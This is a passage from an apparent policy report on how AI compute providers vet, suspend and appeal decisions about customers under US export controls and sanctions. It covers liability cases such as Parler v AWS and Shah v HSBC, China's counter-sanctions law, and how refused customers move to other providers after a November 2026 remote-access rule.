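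A compute provider will find the American order most useful as a test of its original decision. A neocloud would fail this test if it dropped a lawful customer because a newspaper had criticised the customer, without any concern about ownership or use. The UK rule is more useful to a customer because it provides for a specific explanation and an outside body that can examine it.

### Appealing against a government decision

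An appeal to the provider can correct only the provider's own mistakes. If a customer appears to be on the BIS Entity List, the provider can check whether it has confused the customer with a listed company of a similar name, but it cannot overturn a listing.

A company listed by BIS that wants its entry removed or changed must write to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and explain why. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

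The committee normally votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the request, but its members can agree to postpone the vote. BIS then tells the company the result, which the company cannot appeal within the department. The whole process often takes far longer. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company, in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for mass monitoring. It removed the company eight months later, in October 2024, after Sandvine had changed its ownership and leadership and begun leaving dozens of countries. The training run in the worked example would take less than half that time.

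Megaspeed could use the same procedure. Since BIS based its listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, proving that no past shipment broke the rules might not be enough. Megaspeed would probably also need to show who owns it, where its chips are and how it now checks its own customers, and then persuade every agency on the committee.

Companies have limited recourse in the courts because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company usually has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company while its case continued.

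If BIS refuses a licence required under the November rule, the appeal must come from the applicant, normally the exporter or the data centre. BIS generally gives the applicant 20 days to respond to a notice that it intends to refuse, and the applicant has 45 days to appeal after a refusal. The customer depends on the provider to do this, so their contract should say whether the provider must appeal and who pays. A company under US financial sanctions instead petitions the Treasury, which has no fixed deadline for deciding.

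### An appeal suited to high-compute customers

No provider appears to publish an appeals process designed for high-compute customers. The following proposal covers suspensions that the provider chose to impose without a government order.

| Stage | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When service stops, or earlier for an announced pause | The provider names the fact in doubt, the evidence that would settle it and the person who will hear an appeal |
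| Interim decision | Two days after the appeal | The reviewer decides whether the customer gets some chips back while the case continues |
| Final decision | Seven days after the appeal | The reviewer restores service, keeps a cap or confirms the suspension, with reasons |
| Extension | Once, for up to seven more days | The provider charges no rent for the extra time |

Days here are calendar days, because an idle cluster costs as much on a Sunday as on a Monday. Seven idle days would cost about $516,000 in the worked example, half the cost of a 14-day investigation. The customer should be able to appeal on the first day, without waiting for the provider to finish investigating. A refused applicant has no idle cluster, so 14 days would be a reasonable deadline for its appeal.

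The person who reviews an appeal must not have made the original decision or earn a bonus from the account, and needs the power to reverse the decision. A neocloud with 40 customers may have only one or two people who understand due diligence, so it could keep an outside lawyer on call or share a panel with other providers. The reviewer should receive the same fee whichever side wins.

In most cases the provider can give the customer its full reasons: "We could not confirm who owns your holding company. Please send its share register." If the full reasons would expose an informant or a method of detection, the provider can give the customer a summary and show the evidence to the reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Commission v Kadi* (2013), a sanctions case. It said that when security prevents full disclosure, the authorities may be able to give the person a summary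 while the court sees the evidence.

Even a summary of the reasons has to be specific enough for the customer to answer. If the provider writes, "We have evidence that a company you did not name is directing the work," an honest customer knows what to disprove, and the provider hasn't revealed its source. A statement such as "Your account presents an unacceptable risk" is too vague to help that customer respond.

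After a verification failure, a customer with 1,024 chips could temporarily keep 128 of them and full access to its storage. It could test its latest checkpoint or continue training slowly, if its software can run on fewer chips. The provider should not offer this during an attack, after strong evidence of a forbidden use, or when there are signs that the customer has a sanctioned owner.

If the customer wins the appeal, the provider should restore the same number of chips, cancel the rent for the time they stood idle and add the lost days to the end of the contract. If it has rented the chips to somebody else, it should offer equivalent ones at the original price. It should also correct its records, so that an unfounded suspicion does not count against the customer next time. Compensation for other losses is a matter of liability.

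### Objections to an appeal

#### Tipping off

Giving reasons can warn a guilty customer that somebody is investigating it. When the law or an agency's lawful request requires secrecy, the provider may have to delay giving them. The reviewer can still read the file in the meantime, so the customer still gets a review. In an ordinary case about a missing document, the customer already knows what the provider asked for, so explaining the decision reveals very little.

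#### Gaming

A dishonest customer can use an appeal to learn how the checks work, or to return with better forgeries, and the earlier base-rate example shows how serious this problem is. After a second review, the large provider still suspected about 26 customers, roughly 16 of them bad and ten honest. If all of them appeal and the reviewer restores 80% of the honest ones, restoring those honest customers saves about $55 million on the earlier figures. Each bad customer restored costs $250 million, assuming refusal prevents half the harm. The appeal therefore does more good than harm only if the reviewer restores fewer than about 1.4% of the bad customers.

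If refusal prevents only 5% of the harm, the reviewer can restore up to about 14% of these customers. The inputs are invented, but they suggest a sympathetic hearing is not enough when the possible harm is great. A successful appeal should rest on new evidence from an independent source, such as a register or an auditor. If doubts remain, the reviewer can restore the customer with capped access. The provider should allow only one appeal unless the customer has new evidence.

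#### Cost

At the banks' figure of 21.41 hours a case, 26 appeals would take about 557 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's time. A provider with 2,000 customers could staff this, and a neocloud with 40 might go a year without an appeal. The larger expense is the rent a provider cancels when it loses an appeal, up to $516,000 for a week in the worked example. This gives it good reason to investigate properly before suspending anyone, but it could also make a small neocloud reluctant to suspend a dangerous customer. Crediting only idle rent limits that risk.

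Providers that review their decisions are also likely to find some mistakes. Complaints to the UK ombudsman and appeals to Anthropic succeed often enough to justify such reviews, although their success rates do not predict the rate for compute customers.

### Small developers and researchers

An honest customer may lack the documents a provider expects. A university laboratory is usually not a company and has no beneficial owners. A group of volunteers building an open model may not be a legal entity, and a start-up may come from a country where the company register takes months to answer requests. According to its Google Cloud guidelines, Google may ask for documents before it restores a suspended billing account, so an honest customer who lacks them could remain suspended.

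Many of these customers rent too little to need enhanced due diligence. A research group that rents 64 H100s for three weeks spends about $97,000 and uses 1.0 million TPP, a twelfth of the BIS threshold. A provider could ask for basic identification and a sanctions check, and request share registers only for larger orders. The greater danger for this group is an automated suspension followed by a slow appeal. A wait of three and a half weeks would outlast its project, and its grant might expire in the meantime.

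When a small customer does need closer checks, the provider can accept other evidence:

- A university can confirm a researcher's post and grant, if the provider contacts it through details it found for itself.
- A volunteer group can name one person who proves their identity and takes responsibility for the account.
- A start-up without a usable register entry can supply a letter from an independent accountant or lawyer who has inspected its ownership records.
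- Someone without ordinary identity papers, such as a refugee, can combine a video interview with references that the provider checks.

These alternatives are easier to abuse than an official register, so they work best with a low cap that rises as the provider learns more about the customer. References also favour people with well-known employers and universities. An independent developer in Lagos may struggle to find a sponsor whom a provider in California recognises, even if her work is ordinary. The provider should let her offer any evidence relevant to its question, and have a person read it before refusing her.

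## Who is liable when the decision is wrong

A customer that was wrongly cut off can regain access to its chips through an appeal, but the appeal does not compensate it for a model released three months late. To recover more than a rent credit, the customer usually has to sue. If a provider instead serves a customer it should have cut off, a government or a victim is more likely to bring the claim.

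| | Cutting off an honest customer | Serving a customer it should have cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act against the provider | The customer | BIS, the Treasury, prosecutors, victims |
| Usual basis | Breach of contract | Export controls, sanctions, negligence |
| What limits the sum | The contract, which the provider often wrote | Statutes and the courts, whatever the contract says |
| What the argument is usually about | The wording of the suspension clause | What the provider knew, and when |

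### Breach of contract

A customer that sues over a suspension normally has to show that its contract did not allow it. A rejected applicant has no contract, so it rarely has a claim. Discrimination is an exception. US federal law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, and the Supreme Court has read this to include ancestry, so an applicant rejected because its founders have Chinese ancestry might have a claim.

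If the customer wins, the court tries to put it in the position it would have been in had the provider kept its promise. For the company in the worked example, damages could cover the extra cost of replacement chips, the cost of repeating any lost training, and profit lost to the delay. The company must take reasonable steps to limit these losses, such as renting elsewhere.

Cloud contracts usually reduce this sum by excluding lost profits and other indirect losses, and by capping the rest at the fees the customer paid over some period, often the previous 12 months. AWS's standard terms have long done both. Courts generally enforce such limits between companies, with exceptions. For example, New York courts generally refuse to let a company limit its liability for gross negligence, and English law requires a limit in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

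#### Illegality and force majeure

A provider has a good defence if the law forbade it to continue serving the customer. American and English courts generally excuse a company from a promise that a later law has made it illegal to keep. But the service has to be illegal and not just risky, so a missing share register is not enough. If a licence would have made the service legal, the provider may also have to show that it applied for one.

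Liability also depends on whose law forbids the service. English courts excuse a company from performing a contract when doing so would be illegal in the country where it has to perform. Suppose English law governs the neocloud's contract with a Chinese customer, and the data centre is in Malaysia. The November rule is American, and Malaysian law does not forbid the service. The neocloud could face a BIS penalty if it continues and a claim for damages in London if it stops, unless the contract names US export controls as a ground for stopping.

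Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. These clauses often cover government action but usually require prompt notice and a reasonable effort to overcome the problem. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), US sanctions on a customer's parent company threatened to delay the customer's dollar payments to a shipowner, so the customer offered to pay in euros. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse because the contract specified dollars. By the same reasoning, a neocloud that promised chips in Johor would probably not have to accept the customer's offer to move the work to Texas.

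Force majeure clauses, as usually worded, do not cover a customer's failure to answer questions. A provider that signs a contract today would also struggle to argue that the November rule was unexpected.

Most disputes depend on what the contract says. If it lets the provider suspend service when a customer has not proved who owns the company within ten days of a written request, the two sides can only argue about whether the proof arrived in time. Without such a clause, they have to argue about whether the provider's suspicion was serious enough to meet a broader ground for suspension.

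### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts, ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend Parler's service at 11:59 pm the next day because Parler was not controlling posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to restore the service while the case continued.

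Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, breaking the contract and interfering with its business. The contract claim relied on a clause that let either side terminate for a material breach that the other had not fixed within 30 days. In its brief, Parler (2021) complained that AWS had acted just over 24 hours after giving notice of a breach.

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused Parler's request for an injunction on 21 January. The judge noted that the contract let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and that AWS could suspend a customer that was in breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. Parler was therefore unlikely to win its contract claim.

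An injunction also depends on whether the claimant would suffer harm that money cannot repair, on which side would suffer more, and on the public interest. Parler said it faced extinction. The judge accepted that such harm might be irreparable, but Parler had conceded that damages could compensate for much of it. She also found that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent posts.

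The judge did not dismiss Parler's claims. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that Parler had only a bare-bones website at the time, through a Russian-owned service. Parler returned with a new host in February, then dropped the federal case in March and sued AWS in Washington state court. No court appears to have given a final ruling on whether AWS broke the contract.

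A customer that fails due diligence will probably find it as hard as Parler did to get its service back through an early court order, if it has broken a term of a contract with a similar clause. But the ruling is much less help to a provider whose customer has merely failed to produce a document. Parler's undisputed breach was central to the contract claim, and the violent posts weighed heavily in the court's assessment of the public interest. The neocloud in the worked example has only an unanswered question about a holding company. AWS's June 2026 terms also require a material breach, so even AWS might now have to show that the missing document was important.

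Parler's conspiracy claim failed at this stage because it had no evidence that AWS and Twitter had agreed on anything. Providers that want to share information about customers could face a stronger claim if they also agree to refuse everyone on a shared blacklist, because that agreement would be the kind of evidence Parler lacked.

### Nayara Energy v. Microsoft

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. In The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara* (2025), Nayara blames the suspension on "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and says it has asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order to restore service.

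WorldECR (2025) reports that Nayara filed its petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act and accused Microsoft of breach of contract. The Act lets a court grant temporary relief in a dispute that will go to arbitration. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that Nayara withdrew its petition and that the court left it free to return if the problem recurred.

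The court never decided whether EU law required Microsoft to stop or whether Microsoft had broken its contract. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped get service restored, but Microsoft did not publicly explain its decision at the time and may simply have received new legal advice. Nayara would also have struggled to prove how much the suspension cost it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had already cut its operations because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

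Nayara's ownership was public and the law had changed, so it had not failed a check in the ordinary sense. It was more like an honest customer with a Chinese parent company than one that hides its owners. The case is still relevant to a provider with an Indian subsidiary, because a customer can take the provider to a local court within days, and the judge may have no duty to apply the foreign law the provider is trying to obey.

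### Penalties for serving the wrong customer

The main US export-control statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, while most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Their maximum penalties are almost the same. The civil penalty amounts below date from January 2025, and the agencies adjust them for inflation.

| | Export controls | Most financial sanctions |
|---|---|---|
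| Civil penalty for each violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal penalty for each wilful violation | A fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison | The same |
| Does a civil penalty require knowledge? | Yes, under the November rule's test for data centres | No |

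BIS can also ban a company from receiving goods covered by the EAR.

It is unclear how BIS would value a transaction under the November rule. If it used the rent, the maximum penalty in the worked example would be twice that, or $13.3 million. But the rule applies to the transfer of chips, so BIS could argue for using the value of the chips instead. Assuming each H100 is worth $25,000, the 1,024 chips are worth $25.6 million and the maximum penalty would be $51.2 million.

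#### Recent enforcement

No US agency appears to have penalised a compute provider for renting chips to a forbidden customer. The November rule is less than three weeks old, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as outside the EAR. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, may become the first test case. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

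Prosecutors have so far focused on people who sell or ship hardware. On 1 October 2026, they arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles and accused him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He has not been convicted. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration.

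The German manufacturer Bosch does not rent out chips, but its case is a useful comparison because it is complete and the penalty is known. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch sold controlled goods and software to the Chinese company Huawei between 2020 and 2024. The penalty was half the value of the sales, or a quarter of the maximum under the statute's "twice the value" formula. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch avoided criminal prosecution because it cooperated.

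Penalties are likely to rise. The two departments say monetary penalties in export-control cases have increased eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, though they made the claim while defending their handling of Megaspeed and gave no underlying figures. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that penalties are rising and notes that pending legislation could raise them further.

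#### Claims by victims

A hospital attacked by someone using rented chips could sue the provider for negligence. The provider's contract with its customer does not limit this claim, because the hospital never agreed to that contract. But the hospital would have to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care and that better checks would have prevented the attack.

US courts have been reluctant to hold companies responsible for what their customers do with an ordinary service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. It stressed that the companies had given the group no special help and had no particular connection to the attack. A neocloud that kept supplying 1,024 chips after receiving a specific warning about its customer would be in a weaker position.

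### What each mistake costs in the worked example

Suppose that on day 45 the neocloud begins to suspect that the person behind the holding company is on the Treasury's sanctions list. It can terminate service, which would be a mistake if the suspicion is wrong, or let the run finish, which would be a mistake if the suspicion is right.

If the customer is honest and gets its checkpoint back, it can finish its model elsewhere. At the advertised rate of $3.53 per chip-hour, the remaining 1.1 million chip-hours would cost about $586,000 more than under the original contract. If the delay also costs it $20 million in profit, an invented figure, its total loss is about $20.6 million. Under a contract that caps damages at the fees already paid, it can recover at most $3.3 million. If the contract also excludes lost profits, it recovers only the $586,000.

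If the owner is under sanctions, the neocloud has already been breaking the law for 45 days. Serving the customer for another 45 days would add $3.3 million of unlawful business and up to $6.6 million to the civil penalty. At the ratio in the Bosch case, the extra penalty would be about $1.7 million.

A neocloud that cared only about its own liability would terminate a customer once the probability that the customer had a sanctioned owner exceeded *D* ÷ (*D* + *F*), where *D* is what it would owe an honest customer for terminating and *F* is the penalty it expects for continuing to serve a sanctioned one. The table excludes the rent it would lose by terminating.

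| What the neocloud owes an honest customer | Threshold if a $6.6 million penalty is certain | Threshold if there is a one-in-ten chance of that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss of $20.6 million | 76% | 97% |
| $3.3 million, under a fee cap | 33% | 83% |
| $586,000, with lost profits also excluded | 8% | 47% |

Under the contract, wrongly terminating a customer costs the neocloud much less than wrongly keeping one. With both limits in place, and assuming a penalty is certain if the suspicion is right, the neocloud would save money by cutting off a customer that was 90% likely to be honest. The customer would bear almost all of its $20.6 million loss.

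The right-hand column weakens this conclusion, because a neocloud that expects to escape detection has a reason to keep even a fairly suspicious customer. So does one whose largest customer has negotiated a higher cap or a contract without a clear right to terminate. These figures describe the neocloud's incentives but not what it should do, because sanctions law forbids serving a customer whose owner is on the list, and neither column includes the harm a bad customer might do to other people.

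### Legal shields for good-faith decisions

Some laws protect a company that cuts off a customer to obey them. The strongest protection is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, at 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(3). Complying with an order or regulation under the Act releases the company from its obligation to the customer to the extent of its compliance, and no court can hold the company liable for anything it did or failed to do "in good faith" in reliance on the Act.

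If the Treasury lists the customer in the worked example, the neocloud can therefore stop the run and freeze the prepaid rent with little risk of an American lawsuit. The protection is less certain if the neocloud confuses the customer with a listed company of a similar name. An honest mistake might still be protected, but the neocloud would need to show that it relied on the sanctions rules and had a reasonable basis for the match. A vague worry about the holding company would probably not be enough.

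European law has similar protections. The EU's asset-freeze regulations generally protect a company that withholds funds or resources in good faith, unless the customer proves negligence. The UK's sanctions statute protects a company that reasonably believes it is complying.

#### Does export-control law have a shield?

The November rule rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act, which does not appear to contain an equivalent immunity. A provider that stops serving a Chinese customer because of the rule would have to rely on its contract or the ordinary defence of illegality.

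A provider might also argue that it is protected because it relied on the emergency-powers statute, which BIS's rules on end users and end uses, including the new section 744.24, have traditionally cited as a source of authority. A court could reply that the requirement comes from the 2018 Act, which has no such protection. The argument appears untested, so a provider should not base a termination decision on it.

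#### Banks that report suspicions

Under a separate immunity, a US bank that reports a possible crime to the authorities is not liable to the customer for the report or for failing to tell the customer about it. This immunity does not give the bank a general right to close the account, and the safe harbour for keep-open requests covers only banks that keep the account open. Compute providers have neither the immunity nor the safe harbour.

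In the UK, the leading case is the High Court's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012). In September 2006, Jayesh Shah asked HSBC to transfer about $28.8 million to his account in Geneva. The bank suspected that the money came from crime, reported it and waited for official consent, so the transfer took place 13 days after his request. HSBC told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations.

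The bank also delayed a payment of $7,282.50 to one of Shah's former employees in Zimbabwe, who then told the police there that Shah was suspected of money laundering. The Zimbabwean authorities froze and later seized his investments. Shah claimed more than $300 million from HSBC. The British agency that had received the bank's reports said in 2007 that it had not been conducting a criminal investigation into the Shahs.

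HSBC won. Its written terms did not expressly allow the delay, but the court implied a term that did, according to CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements*. The judge recognised that the law could harm an innocent customer and treated this as a risk Parliament had chosen to accept. The bank still went through four and a half years of litigation, ending in a 27-day trial, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Shah v HSBC ends in total legal victory*.

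A British neocloud could use the same reasoning if it had reported a suspicious payment and was waiting for consent to accept or return the money. It could not easily use that reasoning to justify stopping a run over a missing share register. The court implied the term because HSBC risked prosecution if it moved the money, and no similar law requires a compute provider to stop serving a customer it cannot verify. HSBC also faced the question of whether its staff had really suspected money laundering at each stage, which a provider would find hard to answer years later without a written record of its suspicion.

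### When obeying US rules breaks Chinese law

Immunity under American law does not bind Chinese courts. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies anywhere to carry out or help with "discriminatory restrictive measures" that foreign governments take against Chinese citizens or organisations, and those harmed can sue in China. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that neither the law nor the regulations that followed it define such measures.

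Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a case that should worry compute providers. In October 2022, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance camera maker that was on the US Entity List, hired a Singapore shipping company to carry equipment to Panama. The carrier asked who the final recipients were. The subsidiary said some of the goods would go to Venezuela and Nicaragua but refused to give further details, so the carrier sent the cargo back to Shanghai.

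The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier to pay the full value of the cargo, about 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), plus interest. It held that complying with US export controls was no defence and that the parties could not avoid the Chinese law by choosing Singapore law. HSF Kramer's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* points out that the carrier had acted from fear of US penalties and not under an order, but the court still held it liable. The carrier did not appeal. In June 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a representative case, so other Chinese courts are likely to take notice of it.

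The shipper had in effect failed due diligence by refusing to answer a reasonable question, but the carrier still lost because of its reason for asking. A neocloud that suspends a Chinese customer for hiding its parent company could likewise lose if a court decides that its real purpose was to comply with the November rule.

An arbitration clause may not keep the dispute out of China either. Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework* describes a company that withheld about $11.86 million from a Chinese contractor after the US Treasury listed the contractor. The contractor persuaded a Nanjing court to seize one of the company's ships and then sued there, although their contract provided for arbitration.

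Claimants are now seeking much larger sums. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) reports that a Chinese energy company is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks for about $40 million plus interest. That is roughly the total of the oil payments it sent through the banks that were never delivered. Wingtech, a Chinese chip company, is seeking about $1.2 billion from its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and its executives. Both cases were pending when Morrison Foerster wrote.

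A provider's risk depends largely on what it owns in China. A Chinese court can seize the local assets of a large cloud company, but a neocloud with nothing in China or Hong Kong may be able to ignore a judgment if it is willing never to do business there. American courts might well refuse to enforce a Chinese judgment that punished a company for obeying US law.

Due diligence can itself put a provider at legal risk. A Chinese regulation of April 2026 lets the authorities act against anyone who unlawfully collects information about supply chains inside China. A provider that sends an investigator to Shenzhen to trace a customer's owners should get advice on Chinese law first.

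A provider can reduce its exposure by requiring every customer, Chinese or not, to prove its ownership, and by applying that rule consistently. It should also keep Chinese subsidiaries out of the decision and, where time allows, apply for a BIS licence before ending the service. It should not invent a commercial reason for the termination, because that would damage its defence in China if the truth came out and could also mislead BIS.

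#### China's response to the November rule

China objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China appears to have taken no specific countermeasure against the rule by early December.

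The commerce ministry could issue a blocking order, which forbids people and companies in China to comply with a named foreign measure. It first used this power in May 2026, to protect five Chinese oil refineries from US sanctions. The blocking rules are aimed at foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, as the November rule does when it stops a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. A blocking order would be especially difficult for a provider's Shanghai office, because its staff could break Chinese law by helping the head office end the service.

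### Should the law protect good-faith refusals?

Congress could give compute providers a safe harbour from lawsuits when they refuse or suspend a customer in good faith, whether or not the law requires it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is a precedent for protecting voluntary decisions. It protects online services that remove material they consider objectionable in good faith, though it concerns content rather than who a customer is.

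Supporters can argue that the fear of a lawsuit makes providers slow to act, especially against a customer with a large contract and expensive lawyers. HSBC won its case but still spent years defending a decision to wait a few days for consent. If a neocloud sees an attack coming from a customer's machines, it should be able to disconnect them without first asking its lawyers whether the contract allows it. Protection might also let providers tell customers exactly what had worried them, because they would not fear being sued.

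But many providers' contracts already give them a good deal of protection. In the worked example, the neocloud owed an honest customer as little as $586,000 for a loss of $20.6 million. Complete immunity would reduce this to nothing, giving the neocloud a financial reason to terminate at the slightest risk of a penalty. In the earlier base-rate example, 99 of the 117 customers flagged by the first check were honest, so a safe harbour that covered every flag would mostly protect mistakes.

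A provider could also use a missing document as a pretext to drop a customer. If the market price of H100s rose from $3 to $3.53 per chip-hour, the neocloud could earn an extra $586,000 by dropping the customer on day 45 and renting the chips to somebody else for the rest of the term. The customer would struggle to prove bad faith without seeing the provider's internal emails.

A bank that the law forbids to move money also differs from a provider that chooses to end a contract. It is reasonable to protect a company from liability for obeying the law, so the case for immunity is strongest for refusals that the November rule requires. Congress could close the apparent gap there by copying the immunity in the sanctions statute. That immunity would apply only in American courts, so a provider with assets in Shanghai could still face a claim there.

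For voluntary decisions, a narrower rule seems better. It could protect a suspension of up to 14 days, but not a termination, and only if the provider:

- recorded a specific reason before it acted, and had a person review the evidence
- told the customer what would settle the doubt, unless the law required secrecy
- kept the checkpoints safe and charged no rent for the idle chips
- was not negligent, as in the EU's asset-freeze rules

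In the worked example, the neocloud would give up to $1.03 million in rent for a full 14-day suspension. That is enough to discourage it from suspending a customer on a pretext, but probably not enough to stop it acting on a serious warning. An honest customer would still lose two weeks without compensation. Congress would have to decide whether faster action justifies that loss, or whether the government should compensate the customer when the suspicion came from one of its own agencies.

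## Where refused customers go

The main practical objection to refusing customers whom a provider could legally serve is displacement, the movement of refused customers to other, often less careful providers. A provider may accept the legal risk of refusing a customer and find a month later that the customer is training the same model on another provider's chips.

Suppose the neocloud in the worked example turns the AI company away because it cannot confirm who owns the holding company. The next day, a rival signs the company up for the same 1,024 chips without asking any questions, and the company finishes its model on time. The neocloud has lost a $6.6 million order and can no longer see the company's payments, logins or pattern of use, and the rival may not be looking at them. If this happens often, the most doubtful customers will end up with the providers least likely to notice misuse,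 and those providers will grow by taking business from careful ones. On this view, the neocloud would do better to accept the company, cap its compute and monitor its use.

The objection probably overstates what refusal costs the provider. When chips are scarce, a rival that takes on the refused company has 1,024 fewer chips for other customers, some of whom will come to the neocloud that refused it. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the neocloud could rent them the same capacity for about $6.1 million, so it would lose roughly $575,000 plus the revenue from any idle time. Refusal tends to cost the provider most and achieve least when chips are plentiful, because the provider's own chips may stand idle and the refused company will easily find others.

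Whether refusal prevents any harm depends on how many refused customers find a replacement, and how good the replacement is.

### Two public cases

In late June 2024, OpenAI told developers that from 9 July it would block access to its API from unsupported countries, including China. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu were offering to help OpenAI's Chinese users switch. Zhipu offered them 150 million free tokens, the small chunks of text by which such services charge. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its own cloud.

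No one has published how many users moved or which providers they moved to. The case shows that rivals with spare capacity will quickly compete for refused customers when switching means changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder for a company that needs 1,024 connected chips.

The second case involved a much larger customer, the Israeli defence ministry. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had blocked several of the ministry's accounts for breaching its terms, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. Seven weeks earlier, the Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* says the unit held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre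 and appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

If that account is right, the customer left before Microsoft acted, because the newspaper had given it several weeks' warning. The amount of data didn't prevent the move, even though the archive was more than 8,000 times the size of the 923 GB checkpoint described earlier. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a connection of just over 100 gigabits a second. Amazon must have known of the allegations, so publicity may not be enough to stop a rival from considering a customer. But no public evidence shows whether the unit fully replaced the services Microsoft disabled.

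### The market after the November rule

In both of those cases a single company refused, and its rivals were free to accept the customer. The November rule on remote access applied the same restriction to almost every provider outside China that uses US chips abroad, and the early results look different.

Providers began looking for new customers. Three people told CNBC that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). One, the president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule. The other two said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

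Rents fell too. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, gives figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity:

| Date | B300 rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 |

The fall since October is about 7%. Liquid Compute's chief executive said neoclouds in Asia that had supplied Tencent and other Chinese companies now had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US".

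Chinese companies reported shortages. Tencent's president said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the company would probably train its next models later than planned (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to the commentator Parekh's summary of a report in The Information (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

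Prices inside China rose while rents outside it fell. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack on 9 November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by 26 November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. The two reports may not describe the same equipment.

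Asian data centres outside China have spare chips while prices in China are rising, which suggests that the rule has kept many customers from getting the chips they wanted. If Chinese customers had simply moved to other providers, those data centres would have had little to sell. The black market is also a poor substitute for renting. At the top Chinese price, 1,024 B300s would cost about $435 million, assuming eight chips to a server, whereas renting them for 90 days at $7.19 per chip-hour would cost $15.9 million. The buyer would keep the chips, but few start-ups could raise the money.

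#### Reasons for caution

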